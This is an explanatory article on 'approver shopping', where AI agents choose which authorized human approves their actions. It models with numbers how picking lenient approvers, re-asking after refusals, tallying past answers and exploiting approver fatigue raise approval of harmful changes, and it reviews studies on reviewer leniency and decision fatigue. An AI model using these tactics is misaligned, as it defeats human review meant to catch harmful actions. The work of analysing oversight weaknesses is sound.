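# AI agents choosing which authorized human to ask for approval

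## How AI agents ask for approval, and who decides whom they ask

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Organizations that let agents handle payments, customer records or live software usually require a human to approve some of those actions first. In most workplaces more than one person has the authority to approve them, so someone or something has to decide whom to ask. If the agent chooses, it can get an approval that satisfies every rule of the system but is still poor evidence that the action was acceptable.

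Approver shopping means choosing an approver, or asking another after a refusal, because that person is more likely to say yes. The name follows "ratings shopping", in which bond issuers look for the credit rating agency that will give them the best grade.

### From tool call to approval

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding software offers it, such as a database query, a shell command or a way to send email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agents' permissions, describes how a model uses them. The software shows the model a description of each tool. The model then writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names one tool and the values to pass to it. The host program executes the request and returns the result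 to the model, which may change its plan in response. The review's definition of a tool call covers both reading a file and deleting one, though the consequences differ.

An approval gate is the point at which software holds a tool call until a person answers. The software has to enforce the pause because a model that is only instructed to ask first may not do so. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes one such gate, in which a developer marks a tool as requiring approval. When code written by the model calls that tool, the runtime records the tool's name and arguments and pauses before executing the call. A person can then approve or reject the request in an interface. If the person approves, the runtime reruns the code, using logged results for the earlier steps, then executes the held call and continues. For longer tasks, Cloudflare also offers a gate that can wait for months.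 Its sample code for an expense claim sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after twenty-four.

UK AISI's *Tool Approval* describes how human approval works in Inspect, the model-testing software published by the UK's AI Security Institute. By default, Inspect shows the approver only the function's name and arguments, though developers can add context or a more readable layout. The person can approve the call, reject it or end the run. A rejected call does not execute, and the model receives an explanation of the rejection. The agent may then propose something else, unless the system's designers have made a rejection stop more than that one call. For agents that run their own tool loop, Inspect prompts the model to try again and ends the run only after three rejected responses in a row.

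Suppose an agent maintains the software behind an online shop. It finds a fault, writes a correction, and proposes to install it on the production servers, the machines that customers use. The company has authorized five engineers to approve such changes. Each is an approver, someone whose agreement is enough under the system's rules to let the agent carry out the action. Together, the five are the approver pool. The gate holds the proposed change, an engineer receives the request and agrees, and the software installs the correction, but this process does not determine which engineer receives the request.

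### Who picks the engineer

Existing products determine who approves a request in three ways: the agent or the program around it names the approver; the request goes to the whole pool of approvers and the first answer counts; or a component outside the agent assigns the request to an approver.

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, or CIBA (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), is a formal standard for how a program can obtain consent from a person who is not sitting in front of it, typically through that person's phone. The program, called the client, sends its request to an identity provider, the server that can identify users and reach their devices. The client must name the person to be asked by including exactly one of three kinds of hint. The hint can contain, for example, an email address, a phone number or a token that the provider issued earlier. The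 provider checks that the hint is valid and matches a real user, then contacts that user, or returns an error if the check fails. The client can also supply a short message for the person's screen, so that the person can match the request on the phone to the transaction that prompted it.

Fernandez and colleagues give as examples a bank teller who authenticates a customer, a call-center worker who authenticates a caller, and a shopper who authorizes a payment at a till. Only one person can sensibly answer in each case, so it would be unfair to fault the standard for not covering how a client chooses among several people. The standard does address unwanted requests by letting a provider require a user code, a secret that the client has to get from the user before it can send anything to the user's device. But the checks on an incoming request do not cover whether the client picked the right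 person out of several, or whether a colleague of that person has just refused, so all five identifiers would pass in the company with five engineers.

Auth0, a company that sells login services, applies CIBA to agents. Its *Asynchronous authorization* lists several uses, including an agent that needs permission to deploy a new version of an application to production, which is almost the same as the online shop's situation. The agent's backend sends a request containing a user identifier. Auth0 notifies that user by push message or email while the backend checks at intervals for an answer. If the user approves, Auth0 issues the access token the agent needs to proceed. Developers can attach a structured description of the transaction, so that the user sees the amount and payee of a payment instead of a generic prompt. Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* tells developers to search the user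 directory for the authorizing user and send the request to that user's ID. Auth0 treats each request as new and does not rely on earlier consent. If the user refuses, the client receives an error and the flow ends.

How much choice the model has depends on how a developer wrote the client. If the developer hard-codes one engineer's identifier, the model has no choice. The developer can instead give the model the directory search as a tool and let it fill in the identifier. The identity provider receives the same request either way.

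Some tools let the model choose whom to ask. The code-hosting service GitHub publishes a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. One of the server's tools opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to code, and takes an optional list of reviewers. The model fills in the arguments of its own tool calls, so it can enter a particular engineer's username. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for review requests*, the author of a pull request can ask anyone with write access to the code. Glean's *Request pull request reviews* documents a similar tool for existing pull requests. The code's owners set the rules that determine whether the named reviewer's approval is enough to put the change through.

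The agent platform ZenSearch goes further by giving the agent's preference top priority. According to ZenSearch's *Human Approval*, an agent requesting approval for an action can name a preferred approver. If the name matches, the request goes to that person. Otherwise, the platform looks for the owner of the affected service together with whoever is on call, then the requester's manager, and finally the team's owners. That fallback order is reasonable, but an agent can skip all of it by filling in one optional field. When a team's own policy triggers an approval automatically, the team's administrators and owners decide it instead.

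If a request goes to every authorized approver, the agent doesn't have to choose whom to ask. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes how a company can attach required reviewers to a target such as its production servers. The company can list up to six users or teams, so all five engineers would fit, and the job can proceed once any one of them approves. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* explains that if a job is rejected, the whole workflow fails. Frontegg's *Approval flows*, written for a product that sits between agents and workplace applications, describes a similar design. An administrator selects groups of approvers, and any member can answer. One approval is enough unless the administrator raises the minimum or adds another step, such as a security review after the manager's.

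When the agent sends a request to a group, the first engineer to respond decides, and that person may not be the most careful of the five. The agent still chooses when to send the message and how to word it. GitHub lets companies bar whoever started a deployment from approving it, so that more than one person is always involved. But if the agent starts the deployment under its own account, that setting excludes only the agent, and the engineer who told it to make the change can still approve the result without anyone else looking at it.

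A router is the part of the system, outside the agent, that decides which approver receives a request. GitHub's *Managing code review settings for your team* describes one for code review. When someone requests a review from a team, GitHub replaces the team with a set number of its members, chosen by rotation or workload, and skips anyone whose status is "Busy". GitHub says the feature reduces noise for the team and clarifies individual responsibility for reviews. It does not mention preventing requesters from choosing the reviewer they prefer, and the router acts only when the request names a team. GitHub's tool for agents accepts either a team or an individual as the reviewer, so an agent can bypass the router by entering a username. A company that wants the router to decide has to prevent the agent from requesting individual reviewers.

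### What a valid approval can lack

Approval is supposed to provide a second judgment, from someone who did not write the proposal and may notice what the agent missed, and a named person who can answer for the decision afterwards. Surapani and colleagues focus mainly on responsibility. They argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confine it to what that human delegated, and contest it later, and they find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions. Amazon Web Services addresses both purposes in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, which advises companies to reserve approval for decisions that human judgment can change, and to log who approved what and when.

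Software can verify responsibility fairly well. It can check that the account belongs to one of the five engineers, that the answer came before the deadline, and that the approved change is the one that ran, but it cannot check that the engineer thought about the decision. According to AWS, reviewers who are sent every action tire and start approving by reflex, and review becomes a formality when reviewers see the proposed action without the reasoning, the data or the likely consequences. An option in Frontegg's product goes further and automatically approves any request left unanswered past a time limit, so the agent may proceed without anyone having judged the request. Frontegg recommends the option for low-risk flows and advises leaving it off where the risk is high.

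The choice of approver can remove the second judgment even when the engineer who answers is conscientious. Suppose one of the five takes the defensible view that the automated tests are there to catch faults, and so approves nearly anything that passes them. She approves harmful changes almost as readily as sound ones, so her approval carries little information. If the agent brings every request to her, the standards of the other four stop having any effect, while the company still believes it has five reviewers. The log contains a timestamped approval from an authorized engineer for each approved change, so it looks in order. How much the agent gains by choosing her depends on how much the five differ in their probability of approving a bad change.

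### Forgery, bypass and asking the expert

Approver shopping resembles two more familiar failures, forgery and bypass, which have different remedies. In forgery, the agent fabricates an approval or passes off someone else's answer as the engineer's. ZenSearch guards against this by giving each emailed request its own signed reply address, which works once and only for the intended approver. In bypass, the action goes ahead without approval. GitHub lets administrators override its deployment rules unless a company turns that power off, so an agent holding an administrator's credentials might never need to ask. UK AISI's software prevents one form of bypass for agents that run in a sandbox. By default, it executes a tool on the host machine only if the model proposed that call through the proper channel, and only with the approved arguments. None of these protections addresses approver shopping,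 in which the approval is real, the approver has the authority to give it, and the approval system works as designed.

Asking the engineer who knows the system best is usually a good thing, unlike choosing an approver for leniency. GitHub observes that contributors often know which individual would be the right reviewer for their change. An agent that has just spent an hour in the payment code may know this too, and a rule that forbade it to say so would waste useful knowledge. It is hard to tell from a single request whether the agent chose an engineer for her expertise or her leniency, because the engineer who built the payment system may also be the one who approves changes to it most readily. A rough test is whether the agent would still ask her if she were known to be strict. Going to a second engineer after a refusal is easier to assess, because expertise is a weak explanation if neither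 the proposal nor the facts have changed.

An agent can engage in approver shopping without intending to. ZenSearch tells its users that approvals through the chat program Slack come back within minutes, that approvals by email can take until the next day, and that a run fails if nobody answers its request in time. An agent that has to finish its work under those conditions has a reason to favor whoever replies fastest, and an engineer may reply fast because she reads less. If so, an agent that tracks response times but not strictness will drift toward the most lenient approver. The same would happen if a developer wrote "ask whoever is quickest" into the agent's instructions.

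## How choosing the approver raises the chance of approval

Suppose the online shop's five engineers differ in leniency, the probability that a person approves an action that ought not to go ahead. Engineer A approves 5 percent of harmful changes, B 10 percent, C 20 percent, D 30 percent, and E, who leaves faults to the automated tests, 60 percent. These invented numbers are enough to work out how a free choice of approver affects the chance that a harmful change goes through, whether or not the agent knows the change is harmful.

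If something outside the agent draws one engineer at random, the chance of approval is the mean of the five, (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.60) ÷ 5 = 0.25. An agent that always goes to E gets 0.60. An agent that may try another engineer after each refusal does better still, because the change now fails only if all five refuse it. If the engineers judge independently of one another, that happens with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.40 ≈ 0.19, which leaves an 81 percent chance that somebody says yes. For any pool of approvers the formula is

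1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that approver i says yes and ∏ means multiplying over everyone in the pool.

An agent can raise its chance of approval by asking more than one engineer, even if it doesn't know who is lenient. If it picks one of the five engineers at random and, after a refusal, picks another at random from the remaining four, its chance rises from 25 to 45 percent. Knowing which engineers are lenient mostly saves time. An agent that asks E first and then D has a 72 percent chance of approval within two requests, and asking the other three adds only nine percentage points.

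### How much a yes tells the company

The company sees only the approval, not these probabilities, and how far it should trust the approval depends on how often the same engineers approve harmless changes. Suppose A approves 90 percent of harmless changes, B 92 percent, C 95 percent, D 97 percent and E 99 percent. An engineer chosen at random then approves 94.6 percent of harmless changes and 25 percent of harmful ones, so approval is 3.8 times as probable for a harmless change as for a harmful one. This figure is the likelihood ratio of an approval. If it were 1, an approval would give the company no information about whether the change was harmful.

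The ratio of an engineer's approval rate for harmless changes to their rate for harmful ones is 18 for A (0.90 ÷ 0.05), 9.2 for B, 4.75 for C, 3.2 for D and 1.65 for E. An agent in a hurry therefore has most reason to ask E, whose approval is the weakest evidence that a change is harmless. Asking until someone agrees lowers the ratio further, to 1.24, because harmless changes are then almost always approved and harmful ones are approved 81 percent of the time.

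| How the agent gets its answer | Harmful changes approved | Harmless changes approved | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Harmful share of approved changes, if 10% of requests are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer, drawn at random | 25% | 94.6% | 3.8 | 2.9% |
| Drawn at random, with one more random draw after a refusal | 45% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 4.7% |
| Always engineer E | 60% | 99% | 1.65 | 6.3% |
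| One engineer after another until someone agrees | 81% | almost 100% | 1.24 | 8.2% |

The last column shows the share of changes reaching the production servers that are harmful, which is the effect a company would notice. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 900 harmless. Randomly drawn engineers approve 25 of the harmful changes and 851 of the harmless ones, so the share is 2.9 percent. If every request goes to E, she approves 60 harmful and 891 harmless changes, and the share is 6.3 percent. With no approval gate it would be 10 percent. If the agent asks until someone agrees, it is 8.2 percent, and the five engineers stop 19 of the 100 harmful changes. With the same standards, they stop 75 when drawn at random, and they answer fewer requests.

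### When the engineers miss the same things

The 25 and 60 percent figures hold regardless of how the engineers' judgments are related. The 81 percent figure assumes independence, meaning that B is equally likely to approve a harmful change whether or not A has refused it. This is rarely exactly true, because some harmful changes are obvious and others are well hidden. B is therefore more likely to refuse a change that A has refused than to refuse the average harmful change.

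At the extreme, all five engineers find the same harmful changes hard to spot and differ only in how many they miss. E misses the hardest 60 percent, D the hardest 30 percent, and so on to A, who misses only the hardest 5 percent. E would then approve every harmful change that any colleague would approve, so asking the others as well as E would not raise the chance of approval above 60 percent.

For a case in between, suppose half the harmful changes are blatant and half are well hidden. A and B approve none of the blatant ones, C approves 5 percent, D 10 percent and E 30 percent. Of the hidden ones, A through E approve 10, 20, 35, 50 and 90 percent, respectively. Each engineer's average is the same as before, but an agent that asks until someone agrees now succeeds 69 percent of the time instead of 81. That 69 percent is an average over both kinds of change. Compared with asking one random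 engineer, asking around raises the chance of approval from 9 to 40 percent for blatant changes and from 41 to 98 percent for hidden ones. The approval requirement therefore stops almost none of the hidden changes, which most need a careful reader.

Approvers' judgments can also differ more than they would by chance. If one engineer knows databases and another knows networks, each may approve a harmful change that the other would catch, and the chance that at least one of them approves can rise above 81 percent. This mix of expertise helps a company that requires everyone's approval, because a harmful change has to get past every specialist. When one approval is enough, as under GitHub's rule for deployments, the mix makes a harmful change more likely to be approved, because the agent needs only one person who misses the problem.

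### What an agent could learn from past answers

So far the agent has either known exactly who was lenient or known nothing. In practice it would have a guess. Suppose it predicts each approver's leniency and asks whoever has the highest prediction. Its chance of getting a harmful change approved then exceeds the pool's mean by roughly

ρ σ mₙ

Here σ is the standard deviation of true leniency among approvers, and ρ is the correlation between the agent's predictions and their true leniency, from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect knowledge. The last factor, mₙ, is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two approvers, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

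The formula follows in two steps if leniency and predictions of it are both roughly bell-shaped. The highest of n predictions is on average mₙ standard deviations above the mean prediction. Because predictions are imperfect, the chosen approver's true leniency is on average only ρmₙ standard deviations above the mean leniency, and multiplying by σ converts this to a probability.

If the approvers' chances of approving have a mean of 25 percent and a spread of 20 points, close to that of the five engineers, perfect prediction adds 23 points in a typical pool of five, for a chance of 48 percent. (The shop's pool gives 60 percent because E's chance is further above her colleagues' than expected from a bell curve.) A mediocre prediction, with ρ = 0.5, still raises the chance to 37 percent, or to 44 percent in a pool of twenty with the same mean and spread. A company may well enlarge its pool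 so that requests don't wait, but if the agent chooses the approver, the larger pool also gives it more people to choose from.

The agent could get this knowledge just by tallying who said yes. If one request in ten is harmful, E approves about 95 percent of everything she sees and A about 82 percent. It takes a while to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. The usual formula for the reliability of an observed rate, which compares the real differences between people with the noise of a short record, puts ρ at about 0.4 after ten answers from each engineer and about two-thirds after forty. The chance that a harmful change is approved therefore rises from 25 percent with no record to about 34 percent after ten answers each and about 40 percent after forty. An agent that starts every task with no memory stays at 25 percent unless it can read the old requests.

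People's answers can be predicted from a short history. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an imagined personal assistant could share particular pieces of their data with particular services. They then built a predictor to answer for users and spare them constant prompts. It combined a language model that read a person's earlier decisions with a method that used the decisions of people who had answered similarly. Using age, education and attitudes to privacy but no history, it predicted 66.9 percent of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 77.7 percent with decisions from one to four earlier queries, and to 85.1 percent with the full history of four to sixteen queries.

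The first of those figures is worse than it looks, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test data were permissions, so a program that always guessed yes would have been right 69 percent of the time. Knowing a person's past answers helped on this measure, but knowing what sort of person was answering did not. The test was also easier than real life in one respect, since Wu and colleagues kept only the answers "always share" and "never share" and dropped the undecided ones. Sharing one's own calendar is also very different from approving a change to production servers. The study shows that a handful of past answers can reveal a good deal about a person, but it doesn't establish how much they would reveal about an engineer's leniency.

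The predictor was right more than 90 percent of the time for about a third of the participants, but only 49 percent of the time for one. That participant was willing to share data about travel, health and the smart home but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life, and the predictor repeatedly applied the pattern from one group of topics to the other.

An agent could gain from choosing its approver even if everyone in the pool were equally lenient on average, because a person may be more lenient about some kinds of requests than others. Suppose two engineers each approve 30 percent of harmful changes. One approves half of the harmful database changes and a tenth of the harmful network changes, and the other does the reverse. If harmful requests come equally from both areas, an agent that sends each one to the engineer who is more lenient in that area gets 50 percent approved.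 A company that compared the engineers' overall approval rates would find no difference.

An agent's record of who tends to approve its requests can also mislead it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Their warning concerns permission systems that learn from their users, but it applies equally to an agent's record of approvers. Someone who approved thirty requests during a tiring week may be strict again the next week.

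### How far real approvers differ

The ideal study would give the same harmful requests to many people with real authority to approve them and record how often each person said yes. Each existing study does part of this.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the largest record of individual reviewers, covering 11,429 reviews by 400 people. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI coding agents for public GitHub projects. In the earlier half of each person's record, about 30 percent of reviews were approvals. Fifty-two of the 400 never approved anything, and five approved everything. Luck cannot explain this spread, because if all 400 had shared the same 30 percent chance of approving and had done only ten reviews each, about eleven would have approved nothing and almost certainly nobody would have approved everything.

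Leniency can explain only part of the spread in that record. The reviewers worked on different projects and saw different changes, so some will have approved more because they were sent better code. A GitHub review can also end in a comment that neither approves the change nor asks for corrections, and more than half of the early reviews ended that way. Some of the 52 may leave comments and let a colleague decide.

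Two surveys address whether the differences come from the person or the kind of work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much independence they give coding agents in each of eleven activities, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities explained only 2.1 percent. Some of the remaining 70 percent may come from developers being relaxed about one activity and strict about another, as in the database and network example above.

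Developers whose ratings gave agents more autonomy also tended to say that they approved actions without close review more often. This link held for 48 of the 77 pairings of an activity with a type of action. Overall, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Both the autonomy ratings and the answers about review are self-reported.

The survey by Salerno and colleagues finds a similar range of habits. Among the 107 people who answered its questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default (respondents could pick several answers). Administrator access is something 56.1 percent would refuse outright, and 23.4 percent would refuse outright to allow file deletion. If five people were drawn at random from this group, the chance that all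 five would rule out administrator access is about 6 percent. Those who don't rule it out would be open to a request, though they might not agree to it.

The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to the ideal in one way, because everyone faced the same requests. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In one group, 34 people decided on every action manually. They approved 94.1 percent of the necessary actions and 40.3 percent of the overreaching ones, so the likelihood ratio of a yes was about 2.3. That is lower than the 3.8 for a random engineer in the invented example,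 even though the assistant did not choose who would review its requests.

This group also shows how often a pool of approvers would include someone willing. The overreaching action that the fewest people approved was a public post saying that the user was travelling, which 7 of the 34 approved. If five approvers came from a similar population, there would be a 68 percent chance that at least one would approve the post, and an 89 percent chance that at least one would approve reading recent bank transactions, which 12 of the 34 approved. The problem of blatant and hidden changes does not affect these figures, because each concerns a single action that everybody saw.

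The study is limited evidence about a company's approvers, partly because no real money or data was at stake. "Overreach" also meant only that an action fell outside the assigned task, and some of the seven overreaching actions were fairly innocent, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. Yan did not report how many overreaching actions each participant approved, so the splits could come from a few people who approved most of them or from everyone approving one now and then. Asking one person after another helps an agent get approval in both cases, but picking one person in advance helps only if the same people are consistently lenient.

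The chance of approval can depend as much on how the system asks as on whom it asks. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3 percent of the overreaching ones. When a model allowed some actions without asking and passed the rest to the participant, the figure was 46.1 percent. When participants had first written standing rules and the rule for that kind of action was "ask", it was 66.8 percent. The last figure covers only actions that participants had chosen to be asked about, so it does not show that writing rules made anyone more lenient. Still, these differences mean that a leniency score measured in one product may not carry over to another.

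*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives a neater picture of disagreement but weaker evidence, because its three reviewers were language models prompted to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. They sorted 125 proposed agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard, into safe, needing approval, and blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. One reviewer called 87 of the actions safe and another only 45. Since the prompts told the reviewers to differ, the size of this gap is weak evidence of how much people would disagree.

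Yan's study illustrates the kind of disagreement an agent could exploit. The cautious and compliance-minded reviewers agreed fairly well (κ = 0.71), but both disagreed with the pragmatic one, so the dispute was mainly about how much risk to accept. People seem well able to agree on the facts. When Yan had three people label 120 software tools for a separate part of the research, by whether the tools handled sensitive data and whether they affected anyone besides the user, their agreement reached κ = 0.89. In the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues, about 98 percent of answers on music listening history were the same, while answers on account credentials and employment details split almost evenly. An agent that could choose its approver would gain little on requests where most people agree and a lot on requests where they are evenly split.

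These calculations assume that approvers refuse a fair share of the requests they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* suggests that this may be optimistic. When a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine permission prompt in each test session, the testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6 percent). If the average approver lets through 86 percent of harmful actions, approval from anyone has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Approval is then already such weak evidence of safety that choosing the approver can't weaken it much. The choice does the most damage when most of the pool is careful but one or two members are lenient, so a company that has worked hard on its reviewing has more to lose by leaving the choice to the agent.

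### Choosing an expert and choosing a soft touch

An agent may also choose an approver for expertise, as people do. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that developers prefer to invite experienced reviewers, who are more likely to agree with one another than inexperienced reviewers are.

Suppose the shop hires a sixth engineer, F, who knows the payment code well. F approves 98 percent of the harmless changes to that code and 10 percent of the harmful ones, a likelihood ratio of 9.8. If every payment change went to F, and one in ten was harmful as before, about 1.1 percent of the approved changes would be harmful, compared with 2.9 percent if the approver were picked at random from the other five engineers.

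F is as lenient as B, since both approve 10 percent of harmful changes, but F recognizes 98 percent of harmless changes and B recognizes 92 percent. Leniency is how readily a reviewer approves a change when in doubt, so a more lenient reviewer approves more changes of both kinds. A more competent reviewer is in doubt less often, and can approve more harmless changes and fewer harmful ones at the same time. Making a reviewer stricter or more lenient can't achieve both. Choosing an approver for competence therefore raises the ratio, while choosing one for leniency lowers it.

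A company cares about more than the ratio. Approver A, the strictest of the original five, has a ratio of 18, nearly double F's. But out of 1,000 requests, A approves 5 harmful changes and rejects 90 harmless ones, while F approves 10 and rejects 18. A is the better choice only if one harmful change does the company more harm than about 14 needless rejections. That may well be true for changes to a payment system, but it probably isn't for corrections to the wording of a help page, where an agent would help the company by steering requests away from A.

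An agent cannot identify F from a tally of approvals. When one request in ten is harmful, F approves about 89 percent of all requests, which puts F between C and D and well below E, at 95 percent. An agent that relies on the tally will always choose E. Identifying F requires a record of which approved changes later caused harm and which refusals were justified. Most of that information becomes available only after the agent has finished its task, if at all. A company could gather some of it sooner by using a method Anthropic describes, in which it occasionally replaces a routine request with one known to be bad, records who refuses, and never carries the request out.

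## Tired approvers and the timing of requests

The calculations so far gave each of the shop's engineers a fixed probability of approving a harmful change. But an engineer who reads the morning's first request closely may only glance at the fortieth, or at one that arrives ten minutes before a release. So an agent that always asks the same person can get different answers depending on when it asks. One possible reason is approval fatigue, the decline in an approver's scrutiny as requests accumulate.

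### One dangerous command per session

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's study, in which 1,053 professional testers blocked only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands planted among routine permission prompts. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study, and they answered a coding agent's prompts in a purpose-built environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation measured.

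Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 percent of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5 percent of the time. If testers approved nearly all the harmless prompts throughout, the likelihood ratio of a yes fell from about 1.2 to about 1.05. Most of the weakness in their approvals was there from the start, since even fresh testers let through about five in six dangerous commands.

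Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands. A perfectly attentive user who saw one bad request in every 33 would also approve 97 percent. Anthropic interprets the figure as a sign of reflexive clicking, partly because users reject far more of the plans the agent presents. The tester study is better evidence because the experimenters knew the right answer.

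The result has limits. The testers may have been less careful because they were not protecting their own code, though knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its own product, in which an automatic classifier makes most of these decisions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so a low human score helped the company's case. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, such as those covered by the online shop's approval gate.

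The gap between 17 and 5 percent is also hard to attribute to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the beginning. And if individual testers did become less careful, they may have been learning rather than tiring, since it is reasonable to expect another harmless prompt after seeing 50 of them.

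Eric Brandwine, a vice-president of Amazon Security, describes this kind of learning in an interview reported by the French technology site Clubic. In his example, staff on a hospital ward where alarms sound constantly react to every alarm on the first day, but stop reacting after enough false ones. He expects the same of someone who approves an agent's actions several times a minute, except that the decline goes unnoticed for longer. A break may restore an approver who is tired, but one who has learned that the alarms are false will still believe it afterward. Occasionally planting a request that is known to be bad might help with that.

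### A model of a tiring approver

Turan built a simulation around a simple formula for how an approver's reliability declines:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the approver has received, and r(ℓ) is the probability that the approver stops a dangerous action after that many requests. The approver is fully reliable up to a capacity of C requests. Each further request lowers reliability by a fixed amount, the slope, until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan set the slope to 0.02 and the floor to 0.2, and tried capacities of 10, 25 and 50. He assumed both the shape of the curve and the numbers rather than fitting them to measurements of people.

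An approver with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, but only one in five from the 65th onward. If the shop's agent makes 100 requests in a day and the company spreads them evenly among the five engineers, each reviews 20 at full reliability. If one engineer gets all 100, their reliability averages about 56 percent.

| Requests sent to one approver | Average reliability | Reliability on the last request |
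|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 94% | 70% |
| 60 | 79% | 30% |
| 100 | 56% | 20% |

Turan's approver makes no mistakes while fresh, but everyone at the shop does. If tiredness reduces, in the same proportion, the share of harmful changes that each engineer normally stops, an agent that keeps asking the most lenient engineer makes her even more lenient. Engineer E stops 40 percent of harmful changes when fresh. If she gets all 100 requests, with the harmful ones spread evenly among them, she stops about 22 percent, and the likelihood ratio of her yes falls from 1.65 to about 1.3.

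A company might respond by sending everything to A, its strictest engineer. Under the same assumptions, A would approve 47 percent of the harmful changes instead of the usual 5 percent. That is nearly twice the 25 percent approved when all five engineers share the work.

These results depend on the assumed curve. A gentler slope or a larger capacity would shrink the penalty for overloading one person, and the formula has no term for rest, so it can't predict how quickly an approver recovers. Turan calls the model optimistic about fresh reviewers, and the results from Anthropic's testers support him on that point. The testers lost about 70 percent of their initial vigilance after 50 or more prompts, and Turan's curve shows the same relative drop at the 60th request. This similarity doesn't confirm the model, because the testers' decline may not have been fatigue and Turan picked his capacity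 for illustration.

### Do people decide worse as decisions pile up?

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. A morning snack and a lunch break divided each day into three sessions. Prisoners whose cases came first in a session got a favorable ruling about 65 percent of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after the break.

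If fatigue caused this pattern, it made the judges refuse more, while Anthropic's testers approved more as prompts accumulated. Both results make sense if tired people choose the answer that takes the least effort. Favorable parole rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavorable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. At most approval gates, approving takes one click, while refusing leaves the work unfinished and may require an explanation. If a company required a written reason for approvals but not for refusals, its tired approvers might become stricter.

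Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) challenged the parole study in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They examined 227 further decisions and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge and three attorneys. They concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) notes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

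Glöckner's own objection is first to the size of the effect. A fall from 65 to 5 percent is a standardized difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories repeated an experiment on mental depletion, the proposed cause, they found a difference of 0.04. Glöckner then simulated a judge who never tires or errs but avoids starting a long case just before a break. Because favorable rulings take longer, this judge tends to leave them for the start of the next session. The simulated rate of favorable rulings fell about as steeply as the real one. This explanation requires the judge to know roughly how long the next case will take, and without that foresight the simulated drop was only about 15 percent.

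*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the Israeli parole boards using newly collected data on decisions from 2005 to 2008. It found a similar but weaker pattern, which the presence of a lawyer did not explain. It also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges' planning was the main cause. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this was not an independent replication. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) found that judges in a large urban court system released somewhat fewer defendants in the hours before lunch and before dinner. Timing plausibly has some effect on judges, but probably nothing close to the fall from 65 percent to almost zero reported in the original study.

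The literature outside the courts is large, and most of it reports evidence of decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them about healthcare. One of the five on financial analysis used 605,835 earnings forecasts and linked a high number of forecasts in a day to lower accuracy and more reliance on rules of thumb. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the number of positive studies is less impressive than it looks, because few of the researchers had committed in advance to what would count as fatigue. With enough freedom in the analysis, a rise in prescriptions and a fall in operations can both pass as evidence for it.

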